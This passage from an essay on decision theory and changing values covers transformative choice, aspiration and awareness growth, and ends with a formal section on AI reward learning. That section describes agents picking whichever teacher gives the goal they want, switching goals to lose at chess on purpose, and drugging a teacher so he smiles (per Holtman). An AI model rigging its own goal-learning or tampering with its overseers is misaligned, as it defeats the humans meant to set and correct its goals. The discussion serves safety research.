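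The philosopher Sarah Moss, whose view Pettigrew discusses at length, has a different worry about the statistics. Suppose that among parents with a lot of help from relatives, 25 percent rate parenthood at 10, 60 percent at 3 and 15 percent at −12. The expected value for a woman in this group is 2.5, compared with −0.8 for parents in general. She also belongs to other groups, by age or income, whose figures she may not know. Moss argues that probabilities based on the general figures then aren't knowledge, and that only knowledge can give her a reason to act when so much is at stake. What she may do depends on how a decision theory treats a range of probabilities. A permissive theory allows any option that is best by at least one of them, so she may have a child or not, while a strict theory requires an option to be best by all of them and so allows neither choice.

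Pettigrew points out that this has little to do with parenthood. A doctor whose treatment cured 98 percent of trial patients can't rule out that it works less well for people like her current patient. If Moss's reason prevents the woman from deciding rationally, it also prevents the doctor from doing so.

### Deciding without the missing number

Paul thinks people can still choose rationally, but on a different basis. The woman can ask how much she values discovering what it is like to be a parent, whether or not she would enjoy it. Pettigrew objects that this leaves out almost everything else that matters to her, and that one could just as well tell her to consider only the moral value of having a child, or only its aesthetic value. Strohmaier and Messerli add that Paul seems to break her own rule that a choice is authentic only if the person imagines the outcomes, since valuing a discovery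 for its own sake doesn't involve imagining what one will discover.

Reuter and Messerli proposed in 2018 that a prospective parent may not need a number for the value of the experience. In an example from Strohmaier and Messerli, a woman gives her partner 40 percent of the weight in her decision, money 35 percent and the experience itself 25 percent. For each consideration, she divides one point between the two options and multiplies each share by the weight. Her partner is wholly in favour of a child and money favours neither option, so having a child scores 0.40 + 0.175 = 0.575 before she considers the experience. Remaining childless scores 0.175, and could reach only 0.425 even if the experience counted entirely against having a child.

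This works only because the method caps how much the experience can matter. Paul holds that the experience could be good or bad enough to swamp everything else, as in Pettigrew's example, where a minority's −12 outweighs the majority's satisfaction. Reuter and Messerli found that the people they surveyed didn't give the experience enough weight to prevent a decision. But Chituc, Paul and Crockett suggested in 2021 that people may give it a low weight just because it is hard to evaluate. *Rational transformative decision-making* accepts that swamping is possible and proposes a way for people who want the transformative outcome to control it, using what they know from earlier decisions.

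Mathony and Messerli studied whether people are worse at imagining transformative experiences than ordinary ones. According to Strohmaier and Messerli, that study found no systematic difference in how well people predict their later happiness in the two cases. This counts against Paul's claim that parenthood is special, at least if predicting one's happiness is a fair test of imagining an experience. It gives less support to deciding by imagination, since people often predict their happiness badly.

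The John Templeton Foundation describes a project in which Paul and a colleague, Xie, survey expecting parents before and after the birth to find out whether new parents feel they have learned something profound that they could not have learned otherwise. Such a survey could also help separate learning from change if it asked people before the birth how they rate having a child and how they expect to rate it a year later. A woman who rates it 2 and expects to rate it 9 already expects her values to change. If she answers 2 to both questions but later rates it 9, her values may have changed without her foreseeing it, or she may have learned that parenthood is better by her old values than she thought.

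## The music student: coming to value what one could not describe

A student who finds symphonies dull, but suspects that she is missing something, has to work at coming to value them, whereas a woman who has a child may come to value parenthood without trying. The student enrols in a course, plays the same movement six times and asks her teacher what to listen for. Callard calls this effort aspiration, which is also the title of her 2018 book about it. On the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, she defined aspiration as the process of rationally coming to value something new over time. By "rationally" she means that the person does it herself, unlike someone who picks up a value because of forces that act on her. The new value also has to be intrinsic and fairly substantial.

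### Trying to like it

Callard distinguishes aspiration from self-cultivation and ambition, which are often called aspiration too. Suppose a lawyer takes the course because her clients keep inviting her to concerts, and the evenings would be easier if she enjoyed them. Callard calls this self-cultivation, because the lawyer wants a new taste only to serve something she already values. (Callard's own example is a person who tries to enjoy exercise for the sake of her health.) A cellist who already loves symphonies and wants a seat in a great orchestra has an ambition. Achieving it may take her twenty years, but she doesn't have to come to value anything new. The music student is aspiring because she wants to value the music for its own sake and doesn't yet.

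Hanson found it surprising that anybody does this. He thought that a person who seeks out classical music has heard some, liked it, and heard that others like it, so naturally she wants more. Callard answered that the student can do more than hope to like what she hears. She can try to like it, by doing her best to notice what is good in it. Callard thinks this takes much more than an open mind, and that it can fail. People sometimes put years into a field, or into a person they want to love, without success.

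The student's reason for enrolling is hard to state. A music lover goes to a concert for what she hears in the music, but the student can't act on that reason because she can't yet hear it. She has other reasons that she does understand, such as a good grade, her teacher's approval, or the chocolate she has promised herself for staying awake through the slow movement. But she could get all of these and still find symphonies dull, and then she would think the course had failed.

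Callard answers in the book that the student acts on a proleptic, or anticipatory, reason. The grade or the chocolate motivates her now and stands in for the value of the music, which she expects to grasp later. She knows her present reason is not quite the right one and is counting on the course to give her a better one.

Pettigrew let a prospective parent use states such as "being a parent is worth 3 to me". The student could likewise ask people who took the course and give a probability of 0.2 to "symphonies will be worth 20 to me". That might be enough to decide whether to enrol, but she still wouldn't know what to listen for in a symphony. She also wouldn't know whether symphonies would be worth 20 by her current values or by the ones she would acquire. The same problem arose with asking parents.

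Callard expects people like the student to have trouble saying what they are after, and she offered herself as an example. She aspires to a life in which people can put into words whatever they are doing, and she compared living any other way to sleepwalking. Hanson thought this sounded like coming to better understand values one already has. He suggested that our values may be like the interior of Jupiter, which is there but very hard to see.

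### The square on the diagonal

Hanson's view implies that the student liked symphonies all along and has merely found this out. Callard compared her with a pupil in a mathematics class. It is better to say that the pupil learned the mathematics than that he always had it in him and some sounds went into his ears. He attended to some things, considered them and rejected others. Callard thinks people learn what is valuable in the same way.

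Callard also distinguishes learning mathematics from learning that one already knows some. A man who opens an old textbook may discover that he still remembers its contents, and a patient in therapy may discover a value she has had for years. Callard thinks the music student differs from both, because before the course she had no such value to discover by looking inward.

Hanson's answer was that a theorem is true in every possible world. Take a square with sides of length 2 and an area of 4. A diagonal cuts it into two triangles with an area of 2 each, and four such triangles make up the square on the diagonal, which therefore has an area of 8. This holds in every state, regardless of the weather or what the pupil likes. So the probability of "the square on the diagonal has twice the area" is the sum of the probabilities of all the states, which is 1.

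Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. If one claim follows from another, it is true in every state in which the other is true, so its probability can't be lower. Someone certain of the axioms of geometry must then be certain of every theorem, even those nobody has proved. Suppose the pupil is offered a bet that costs 4 and pays 10 if the square on the diagonal has twice the area. He thinks the chance is 0.3, so he refuses. A geometry lesson would lead him to accept and gain 6. But according to the theory the lesson is worth nothing to him, because he would win the bet in every state, which leaves no losing state for the lesson to rule out.

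Callard pointed out that although the theorem is true in all possible worlds, she doesn't know it in all of them. That is correct, and it lets the states record what the pupil knows. But his move from ignorance to knowledge is then a change in him, and ruling out states doesn't explain how the lesson causes that change. He also can't prepare for the lesson by assigning a probability to "I will come to know that the square on the diagonal has twice the area". Nobody can know something false, so if he takes that state to be possible, he has to take the theorem to be possible too, and a theorem that is possibly true is true.

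The logician Jaakko Hintikka proposed another remedy, which is to allow impossible worlds. The pupil could list a state in which the square on the diagonal has three times the area of the original, and the lesson would exclude it. But probabilities would then no longer have to be consistent with logic, and somebody would have to decide which impossible worlds to allow. The remedy would also help the student less than the pupil, because she can't yet describe what she hopes to hear. The pupil understands the claim about the diagonal before he can prove it, so he can write down its alternatives.

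Callard was willing to accept a version of Hanson's view in which people recollect their values, much as Plato thought they recollect mathematical truths they saw in a past life. Her condition was that the account be generous enough about what people can recollect. She noted that Plato would not have expected different people to recollect different mathematics, so perhaps everybody necessarily values the same things. If so, "symphonies are worth a great deal" would, like the theorem, be true in every state, and the student could not learn it by ruling states out.

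If what is good could differ from one state to another, she could learn about it as she learns about the weather. Let A be "I hear the symphony" and G be "hearing it would be good", count good as 1 and not good as 0, and suppose that she wants A exactly as much as she believes G. David Lewis argued against this in his 1988 paper "Desire as Belief". Suppose A and G are independent and each has a probability of 1/2, so their four combinations have a probability of 1/4 each. She then learns that at least one of the two is true. Three combinations remain, with a probability of 1/3 each, so the probability of G rises to 2/3. But she has excluded a combination in which she doesn't hear the symphony, so the average value of hearing it is still 1/2, and her desire no longer matches her belief. Lewis's proof assumes that learning A leaves the desirability of A unchanged. Bradley and Stefánsson replied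 in 2016 that this conflicts with the standard form of Jeffrey's theory, in which anything certain has a desirability of zero. Even without the assumption, they refute every version of the proposal with only two levels of goodness. With more levels, they show that desire can match expected goodness, but only if the content of claims about what is good isn't fixed. This makes such claims a poor substitute for taste states, which were meant to stay fixed while the student learns.

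### Adding, subtracting and re-weighting

In a later conversation, Minds Almost Meeting's *Can We Change Values?*, Hanson was much more willing to let values change. He said people's heads are full of things they picked up hastily, from parents or films, and they should be ready to revise their values as well as their beliefs. Callard agreed that values can change but denied that people can revise them by doubting them. Doubting something means asking whether it is true, and on her account only part of a value is a belief. A person who values square dancing believes it is valuable, wants to do it, and may feel loss or jealousy over it. Callard believes it is valuable and is glad it exists, but she has no interest in it.

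The student starts in much the same position with symphonies. She needs to acquire the desires and feelings that go with her belief that they are valuable, but she doesn't need to doubt anything, since that belief may be quite correct. Callard concludes that we change our values "by adding, not by subtracting". A person comes to care more about something she only dimly appreciated, and other things then matter less to her. Callard bought and collected books as a schoolgirl, but now she throws them out after reading them. She says she can't describe how she stopped caring about books without first describing how she realized it was the ideas in them she cared about.

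Hanson thought this was only a way of framing the story. When someone revises her probabilities, some go up and others go down, and nobody has to call this adding or subtracting. He would say the same about values. He had once wanted the usual marks of academic status but came to want them less, partly because he met people who had them and saw how little they got from them. He had also found other kinds of success more attractive. Callard described him as still wanting status, but only for things that are actually good. Hanson replied that wanting something only under certain conditions is a way of wanting it less.

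Hanson seems right about a student who already understands both kinds of success. If an evening's value to her were a weighted sum of how pleasant it is and how well the music is put together, and the weights went from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.5, it wouldn't matter whether we called the change adding or subtracting. But she can only re-weight values she already has, and Callard gave a reason why adding one she lacks is different. A person can decide which beliefs to throw out by looking through the ones she has, but she can't find a missing value that way because, unlike someone searching a desk for keys, she doesn't know what it looks like. When Callard reads the philosopher Michel Foucault, she thinks she may have to relearn what a good idea is, partly from the book she is judging.

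Another of Hanson's examples fits neither description well. He had become less libertarian after reading about cultural evolution. He had always valued both liberty and a culture's ability to survive, but he assumed they went together, so he never had to rank them. When he noticed that most surviving cultures had not been libertarian, he had to choose. That historical fact explains why he gave up some policies, but not why he ranked survival above liberty, because he may have had no ranking before the conflict. By the end of the conversation, he accepted that standard decision theory assumes fixed values but that people's values change.

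### A third state

Conditioning can't add a state that the person never considered, because it multiplies the probability of each remaining state by the same factor, and the missing state has no probability to multiply. Giving that state a probability of zero in advance doesn't help, because zero times anything is still zero. If she then learned that it was the true state, conditioning would require dividing by zero.

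Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, start from this limitation. Columbus planned for reaching India, turning back or sinking, but could not have planned for finding a new continent. Karni and Vierø build states out of acts and consequences, so that each state specifies the consequence of every act. Suppose the student can go to a concert or a film, and thinks that either might bore or relax her. There are 2 × 2 = 4 states. If she becomes aware of a third consequence, being absorbed, there are 3 × 3 = 9 states, five of them entirely new. If she instead thinks of a third act, such as going to a play, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states, all of which come from splitting the original four according to whether the play would bore or relax her.

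To see what happens to the probabilities, consider only the music course and three ways it might turn out.

| How the course turns out | Value of the course | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| It bores her | −2 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| It relaxes her | 3 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| It absorbs her | 20 | not on the list | 0.2 |
| Expected value of the course | | 0 | 4 |

When the student gives the third state a probability of 0.2, the probabilities of the other two each fall by 20 percent, boredom from 0.6 to 0.48 and relaxation from 0.4 to 0.32. Boredom is still one and a half times as likely as relaxation. Karni and Vierø call this "reverse Bayesianism" because it reverses conditioning. If she later learned that the course would never absorb her, she would exclude the third state and return to 0.6 and 0.4.

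They derive the rule from conditions on her choices. One is that becoming aware of a new consequence doesn't change how she ranks bets that differ only in the old states. If she preferred a bet on boredom to a bet on relaxation before, she still does, as long as both bets pay the same in the new state. Another is that she ranks lotteries over the old consequences as she did before. Her old utilities therefore stay the same, with boredom at −2 and relaxation at 3.

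Proportional shrinking is sensible when the discovery has no bearing on the old states, but some discoveries do bear on them. Suppose one of the student's original states was that everyone who claims to love symphonies is pretending. Once she has been absorbed in one herself, she should rule that state out rather than just lower its probability. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalize the result so that a discovery can also rule out states previously thought possible.

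The theory doesn't supply the 0.2. Karni and Vierø defend this by pointing out that Savage's theory doesn't supply a person's original probabilities either, and takes them from her preferences. The same defence applies to the 20, since once the student is aware of being absorbed, her choices can show how much she values it. But the 20 can't be calculated from her earlier numbers. In another paper, Karni and Vierø quote the economist Kelvin Lancaster, who complained in 1966 that in ordinary consumer theory, a complete record of someone's preferences among the existing goods gives no information about her preferences once a new one appears. Reverse Bayesianism does better, because it keeps the old part of the record. But it doesn't fill in the new part, which accounts for the whole rise in the value of the course from 0 to 4.

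That rise is neither learning by exclusion nor a change in the old values, because the student ruled nothing out and her numbers for boredom and relaxation did not change. We can't use the martingale condition to classify it either, because her earlier expected value was an average over a list that left out the state that mattered. Her teacher, who has seen many students come to love music, could have predicted which way her estimate would move, but the student could not.

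### A number for "none of the above"

Perhaps the student could have allowed for consequences she couldn't describe. People often know that there are things they haven't thought of. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, add a consequence, "none of the above", and let a person give it a probability and a utility. The utility expresses how she feels about the unknown. If the student gives "none of the above" a probability of 0.2 and a utility of 20, she values the course at 4 before it begins. If the unknown frightens her and she gives it a utility of −10, the course is worth −2 and she stays at home.

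Karni and Vierø require that somebody could settle every bet. A person can promise to deliver whatever new consequence is discovered, if there is one, but can't promise an unknown consequence in a state where none is discovered. Someone's attitude to the first kind of promise reveals her utility for the unknown. In their example, a captain sailing from Spain to India can take the familiar route around Africa or go west. He is sure that the familiar route will either get him there or sink his ship. The western route might lead to something he can't describe, so his attitude to the unknown can decide which route he takes. A discovery can also make a person think that less remains to be found, or more. For example, a student who is overwhelmed by her first string quartet may well raise her probability for "none of the above".

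This gives her something like Callard's dim grasp of a value. It also makes the discovery at least partly a case of learning again, because "none of the above" was one of her states from the start. But there is only one unknown consequence, and it has the same utility whichever act leads to it. The student may suspect that she is missing a great deal in symphonies and very little in mountaineering. She could express this only as a belief that symphonies are more likely to surprise her, but she actually thinks the surprise would be better. Their theorem about the unknown also concerns her preferences at a single time, so it doesn't relate the utility of 20 she assigns to the unknown to what she will think of the music when she hears it properly.

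### Old outcomes on a new scale

Dietrich (2016), in *Savage's Theorem under changing awareness*, extends Savage's framework to cover more ways a person's view of the world can be limited. The view can leave things out, as when someone planning a nuclear power station on an island never thinks of a tsunami, or it can be too coarse, as when the planner thinks of a tsunami but not of the direction it might come from. Both limits can affect outcomes as well as states. Dietrich also distinguishes things we merely overlook, such as how salty a dish will be, from things we can't imagine, such as tastes and flavours we have never experienced. The woman with the mushrooms could list "likes them" and "dislikes them" without being able to imagine the flavour, but the student at first has no such list for what her teacher hears in a fugue.

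When awareness changes, Dietrich's agent follows three rules. Events that she conceives of in the same way before and after keep their relative probabilities, as in reverse Bayesianism. Some probabilities, such as those of a fair coin, never change. The third rule concerns utilities, which Karni and Vierø had left unchanged. Outcomes that remain after the change may get new utilities, but only by multiplying the old ones by a positive number and adding a constant.

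Suppose the student first rates a boring evening at 0, a relaxing one at 5 and an amusing one at 10. After she discovers what it is like to be absorbed, she may rate the same evenings at 0, 1 and 2, and an absorbing one at 10. The new ratings of the first three evenings are the old ones divided by 5, so her preferences among them are unchanged, as the parent's were, although she may seem to value being amused much less. Dietrich proves that in general no choice of scale keeps all the numbers the same through every change of awareness. So if the student says she values films less since she discovered Bach, we cannot use the theory to determine whether she does or whether her scale has stretched.

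A person's number for a coarse outcome may not be the average of the numbers she would give to the finer outcomes within it, which matters for the idea that people can clarify their values by thinking. Dietrich calls a person whose numbers always average in this way "classical" and doubts that she is realistic. Someone who can't tell the finer outcomes apart can hardly take their average, and if she could, it would be odd that she doesn't think in terms of the finer ones. His example with probabilities is a man who finds a war between two countries quite likely. When the man considers separately whether the first would attack the second and whether the second would attack the first, he finds both unlikely. His estimate falls when he divides the question in two, although he has gained no information about either country.

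### Dividing an evening in two

In *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), Alex John London and Aydin Mohseni build a theory of reflection on the assumption that Dietrich doubts. They start with an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and both want it. As long as the two think only of sharing the orange or fighting over it, whatever one gains the other loses. When they reflect, the arborist realizes that she wants the seeds to grow more trees, and the baker realizes that he wants the rind for his pastries. The option "share the orange" then divides into a good way of sharing it and a bad one, and the good one gives both of them what they want.

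An agent refines a value, in London and Mohseni's sense, when she divides an option in this way and works out what each part is worth. They use the framework of Jeffrey and Bolker, in which one can always divide a proposition further. An ideal agent would have a value for every proposition, however detailed, but London and Mohseni's agent has values only for a coarse set. She starts with an act A, notices a distinction between B₁ and B₂ that she hadn't considered, and replaces A with "A and B₁" and "A and B₂". She doesn't know in advance how she will rate these, so the model gives her a probability distribution over the possible results of her reflection. Each result specifies the utilities of the two parts, u₁ and u₂, and how likely she would have been to carry out A in each way.

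Suppose the student rates an evening of symphonies at 4 and an evening at home at 2. She has never distinguished between following the themes and having the music on in the background, and is equally likely to do either. She expects to conclude that background music is worth 3. Following the themes might turn out to be worth 9 or 1, with equal probability.

| Result of reflection | Following the themes | Background | Average of the two | Best option |
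|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following is rewarding | 9 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Following is tedious | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Average over both results | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The 4 in the bottom row equals her rating before she reflects. London and Mohseni require this and call it the Refinement Reflection Principle:

U₀(A) = E[U₁(A)],

where U₀ is her utility before reflection and U₁ her utility afterwards. It is the martingale condition for thinking. Reflection is still worth 2 to her, because she no longer has to accept the mixture. She can choose the better way of listening, and her prospects rise from 4 to 6.

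Their main theorem generalizes this. If A is the best of her current options, p is the chance that she would have carried it out as B₁, and V₁ is the value of her best option after reflection, then

U₀(A) = E[p × u₁ + (1 − p) × u₂] < E[max(u₁, u₂)] ≤ E[V₁].

The equality is the reflection principle. The strict inequality holds because the average of two different numbers is below the larger one. London and Mohseni assume here that the agent's uncertainty is spread continuously over the possible results, which makes the chance of an exact tie zero. (The table has only two results to keep the arithmetic short, but neither is a tie.) They also assume that deciding to reflect isn't itself evidence about anything and, in the basic theorem, that reflection has no cost. If each refinement has a fixed cost, she should continue as long as she expects the next one to gain more than that. With expected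 gains of 2, 1 and 0.4 and a cost of 0.5 each time, she should refine twice.

This theorem resembles Good's theorem about free information, but here the gain can have two sources. Dividing the evening gives the student a new choice. She could follow the themes every time and get 5 on average instead of 4, even without learning whether following them is rewarding. Learning that adds another 1. London and Mohseni also let her treat "something I haven't thought of" as an act and refine it, so the theorem covers new options too. She must then already value the unthought-of option at the average of what she will find in it.

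Refinement can also help someone who can't decide how to weigh two values against each other. Say a friend asks the student what she thought of his recital, which was poor. Telling him the truth rates 8 for honesty and 2 for kindness, while changing the subject rates 3 and 6. She doesn't know how much kindness a unit of honesty is worth. Then she distinguishes two ways of telling him. Doing it in front of his parents rates 8 for honesty and −3 for kindness, while doing it privately, with advice on what to practise, rates 8 and 7. Telling him privately is better than changing the subject on both values, so she doesn't have to settle the weights. London and Mohseni prove that reflection has a positive probability of producing such an option whenever the option is among its possible results. This is a modest claim, but people who rush to make trade-offs do miss such options.

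They prove similar results for two people. If one player in a simple game of pure conflict refines an act, both players expect to do better in the best equilibrium of the new game. Two people who bargain over a single good can also both expect to gain from discovering that it has separate parts. These results assume that the two people's discoveries are independent. They don't apply to chess, as London and Mohseni note, because its rules make every new move as bad for one player as it is good for the other.

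### Has she learned anything by thinking?

London and Mohseni distinguish refinement from both learning facts and the transformations that Paul describes. On their account, the agent gives a more precise form to a commitment she already endorses. The orange example fits this description. The arborist wanted new trees all along, and neither her wishes nor the orange changed when she noticed that the fruit and rind can go to different people. She had been treating two acts as one, much as the four-state table for the picnic did not distinguish a park with a pavilion from a park without one.

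In the formal model, though, refinement is learning by exclusion. The possible results of reflection are the states. The student assigns each a probability, reflects, and rules out all but one. The model can represent reflection this way only because it treats her future ratings as unknown facts, and it assumes that those ratings deserve her trust.

The reflection principle can't guarantee that they do. The landowner's pill passed the same kind of test. Suppose the student's reflection reveals nothing about following the themes and only leaves her in a warm or a cool mood towards it, with equal probability. She will then rate it at 9 or 1, and her average rating of the evening is still 4, so the principle holds. But by her earlier values, following the themes is worth 5 in either mood. She will follow them half the time and have the music on in the background the other half, which averages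 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 3 = 4, so by those values she gains nothing. The theorem gives a gain of 2 because it counts each option at her later rating. So refinement is learning if she would already accept each later rating on the supposition that she will reach it. Otherwise it is a change of values in which her later ratings happen to average to her present one.

The principle is also hard for a student who aspires to satisfy. She rates next year's evenings of symphonies at 4, so she must expect to rate them at 4 on average after the course. She can do this if she is pessimistic enough, for instance if she gives herself a one-in-five chance of rating them at 16 and a four-in-five chance of rating them at 1. But if her teacher is very good and nearly everyone who takes the course ends up at 16, the principle requires her to rate the evenings at nearly 16 before the first lesson. She can adopt that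 number on her teacher's word, and it gives her an excellent reason to enrol, but she still won't enjoy the music enough to sit through a slow movement without the chocolate.

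## The learner that can choose its teacher: a formal test for learning

The music student could accept a number on her teacher's word, but a less scrupulous student might look for a teacher who would give her the number she wanted. Suppose an artificial agent doesn't know whether it should make tea or coffee. It has time to make one cup of tea or ten cups of coffee, and each cup of the right drink scores 1. It can ask one of two teachers, and it adopts whatever answer it hears as its goal. It already knows that the first teacher will answer "tea" and the second "coffee". It asks the second, because that leads to a score of 10 and asking the first leads to a score of 1.

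The agent was undecided before and now wants only to make coffee. It chose this goal when it chose its teacher. The teacher told it exactly what it expected to hear, so the agent has ruled out nothing.

The agent would do this even if asking the second teacher subtracted 1 point under either goal, since 9 is still more than 1. It could instead ask the first teacher, lose no points, and make ten cups of coffee anyway. That would be better by both goals, scoring 10 instead of 9 if coffee is right and 0 instead of −1 if tea is right. The agent doesn't do it because asking the first teacher would make tea its goal, and it would then score the ten cups of coffee at 0.

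In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) use a similar example, in which a child asks either its mother or its father whether to become a banker or a doctor. They aim to define how a process like this differs from learning.

### Cake or death

The problem goes back to *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015), which borrows its example from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. In the example, an agent thinks it equally likely that it should bake cakes for people and that it should kill them. It can bake one cake or kill three people, and it can ask which is right before it acts.

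If the agent judges everything by its present values, it won't ask. By those values, a cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5. Asking would make it equally likely to do either, for an average of 1, while not asking leads to three deaths and 1.5. The young Russian had good reason to judge his later self's plans this way, because he didn't expect to learn anything. This agent does expect to learn, so it should judge each result by the goal it will have by then. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks.

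That repair fails if the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it predicts that it would hear "cake". Asking leads to one cake and a score of 1. If it doesn't ask, it stays undecided, causes three deaths and scores 1.5. A sensible person who already knew and trusted the answer would have changed her mind without asking. This agent changes its goal only when it hears the answer, so it avoids asking.

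Armstrong's remedy was a rule he called "conservation of expected ethics". Write C(u) for the claim that u is the right utility function. For every u and every action a, the rule requires

E[P(C(u)) after a] = P(C(u)).

This is the martingale condition applied to goals, and it must hold whatever the agent does. If an agent satisfies this condition and knows that it would hear "cake", it must already be sure that cake is right.

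### Two properties of a learning process

Armstrong and his later co-authors divide this idea into a weaker property and a stronger one. They write μ for an environment, which gives the probability of each observation after anything the agent might do, and so plays the part of a state. The agent starts with probabilities ξ over environments and follows a policy π, a plan for what to do after whatever it has seen. It ends with a complete history hₙ of actions and observations. A reward function R scores complete histories, and a learning process ρ assigns each reward function a probability P(R | hₙ, ρ) after each complete history. Averaging the reward functions gives the expected reward function,

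e(hₙ) = Σ P(R | hₙ, ρ) × R, summed over reward functions.

For an agent split evenly between tea and coffee, this awards half a point for every cup of either.

A process is *unriggable* if, from any partial history hₘ, the sum

Σ P(hₙ | hₘ, π, ξ) × e(hₙ), over complete histories,

is the same for every policy π. In other words, no course of action shifts the expected reward function. The agent with the two teachers fails this test, because its expected reward function is "tea" if it plans to ask the first teacher and "coffee" if it plans to ask the second.

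A process is *uninfluenceable* if there is a rule η, giving the probability of each reward function in each environment, such that

P(R | hₙ, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | hₙ, ξ), summed over environments.

The history appears only in the second factor, the probability of each environment given the evidence. The first factor, which links environments to goals, never changes. This is Hanson's account of learning again, with environments as the states.

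Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. To see why, take the right-hand side of the last equation and average it over the histories that a policy might lead to:

Σₕ P(hₙ | hₘ, π, ξ) × Σ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | hₙ, ξ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | hₘ, ξ).

The policy π has dropped out, because the martingale condition holds for the probabilities of the environments whatever evidence the agent decides to collect.

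Whether a process has either property depends on what the agent believes about its teachers as well as on how it responds to them.

| What the agent believes | Chance of "tea" from the first teacher | Chance of "tea" from the second | Unriggable? | Uninfluenceable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teachers agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Yes | Yes |
| Each teacher's answer is like a separate coin toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | Yes | No |
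| The first will say "tea" and the second "coffee" | 1 | 0 | No | No |

In the first row, there are two environments, and asking either teacher reveals which one is real. In the second, there are four, and a conflict arises in the one where the first teacher would say "tea" and the second "coffee". If the agent hears "tea" from the first teacher, it becomes certain of tea while this environment is still possible, so η must link the environment to tea. If it hears "coffee" from the second, it becomes certain of coffee while the same environment is still possible, so η must link the environment to coffee, which contradicts the first requirement.

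### Losing at chess on purpose

Armstrong and colleagues prove that the weaker property, unriggability, still prevents an agent from making choices like paying the second teacher's fee, where another option is certain to be better by every goal the agent might end up with. They also prove that any riggable process would lead to such a choice under some relabelling of its reward functions.

One test of riggable agents uses a small simulated world, where an agent walks around a grid of twelve squares and loses 0.1 with every move. It can collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoids them and goes for the money. This is worth 4.9 by its undecided goal, but −0.1 by the goal both parents would have given it. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent goes to the mother for her answer,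 even though it already knows what she will say. It ends with 9.5, when going straight to the money would have given it 9.9.

Unriggability doesn't prevent every kind of manipulation. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in a game of chess, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can press a switch that changes its goal to making the other side win. It has an even chance of wanting white to win whether or not it presses the switch, so the process is unriggable. But losing at chess is much easier than winning, so the agent presses the switch and then loses on purpose.

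Like the landowner's pill, the switch passes a test that looks only at averages. Armstrong noticed this gap in 2015. His agent expects to find out which of cakes and deaths is easier to produce, and it can make three of the easier one with the effort needed for one of the other. If it also expects to hear that the right goal is whichever is harder, it scores 1 by asking and 1.5 by not asking, even though its probabilities for the two goals stay at a half on average. He therefore required the test to hold given any fact as well. The chess player fails this stricter test, because once we suppose that the coin lands heads, its goal depends entirely on the switch. Armstrong wasn't sure how to build an agent that passes the stricter test, and thought it might be too strong to be useful.

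The 2020 paper's more practical remedy is to define the goal by what would have happened under some fixed policy. An agent told to maximize "the reward that someone will write in this envelope in an hour" can write the reward itself. If it is instead told to maximize "the reward that someone would have written if we had not turned you on", it can still write in the envelope but gains nothing by it. Likewise, if the drinks agent's goal were "whatever the first teacher would say", it would make tea without needing to ask anyone. The remedy works for any process, but someone other than the agent has to decide which teacher the goal refers to.

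### Adding worlds until it counts as learning

The table has a process that is unriggable but not uninfluenceable, so the two properties differ. However, Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable process, defined on a larger set of environments, that matches it. The two processes give every observation the same probability and have the same expected reward function after every history, so an agent would behave the same way under either. The larger set must be rich enough, and it always is if it contains every deterministic environment. A deterministic environment completely specifies what the agent would observe after each sequence of actions it could take.

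The blog post *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* redescribes the case of the teachers who answer independently as what it calls the ghost scenario. This scenario has two equally likely worlds, and in each, both teachers would give the same answer. Since the agent asks only one teacher, everything it could observe is as likely as before, but its goal now depends only on which world it is in. The two descriptions differ on what the other teacher would have said, which the agent never finds out.

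Even the chess player's trick can count as learning. Suppose there is a fact about whether white or black ought to win. If white ought to win, the coin lands heads when the agent leaves the switch alone and tails when the agent presses it, and the results are reversed if black ought to win. The agent's goal after each combination of switch and coin is then the same as in the original story, and the agent has learned from the coin toss which side ought to win. This account is mathematically sound, and the only objection to it is that pressing the switch doesn't affect the coin.

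Armstrong and colleagues encounter this difficulty themselves in a variant where both parents write down their answers, the child picks whose answer will count, and it then sees both. If the mother wrote "banker" and the father "doctor", the child knows which of the four environments it is in, but its goal still depends on whom it picked. To make the process uninfluenceable, they add twelve environments they call impossible, in which the child's choice alters what its parents have already written.

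So Hanson is right that some apparent changes of value become learning if one allows enough states. The theorem also limits this strategy, which answers part of the charge that such redescriptions are empty. No set of states can turn a riggable process into learning, because every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The prospective mother's choice is riggable because she decides which set of ratings she will end up with by having a child or not, so learning can't account for the whole change.

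But one can still describe her as having fixed values. Armstrong and colleagues point out that any learning process, riggable or not, can be rolled into a single reward function,

R*(hₙ) = Σ P(R | hₙ, ρ) × R(hₙ),

which scores each history by the goal the agent would have at the end of it. Hers would give having a child the 9 she would rate it at as a parent, and remaining childless the 6 she gives it now. An agent that simply had this function from the start would make the same choices, so nobody can tell from the function whether the process behind it was riggable. As with the music lover, fixed values don't imply learning. They are available for every process, whereas learning is available only for some.

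The test also passes some changes that few people would call learning. The Russian's ideals will fade whatever he does, so none of his actions shifts his expected goal. In his place, an agent built to Armstrong and colleagues' design would judge by its final goal from the beginning, as Arntzenius's Desire Reflection recommends, and would keep the land. The change would fail the test only if the Russian could do something to preserve his ideals, such as staying away from other landowners.

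The computing scientist Koen Holtman raises a further objection in a comment on *learning and manipulating learning*, a blog post that introduces the 2020 paper. Suppose an agent's goal is to make its teacher smile as much as possible, and nothing it does can change that goal. The learning process passes both tests, but the agent has a strong incentive to give the teacher a drug that makes him smile. Holtman concludes that the mathematical property doesn't provide the protection its name suggests. He seems right about safety, but uninfluenceability still gives a reasonable result as a test for learning, because the agent is tampering with the teacher and not with its own goal.

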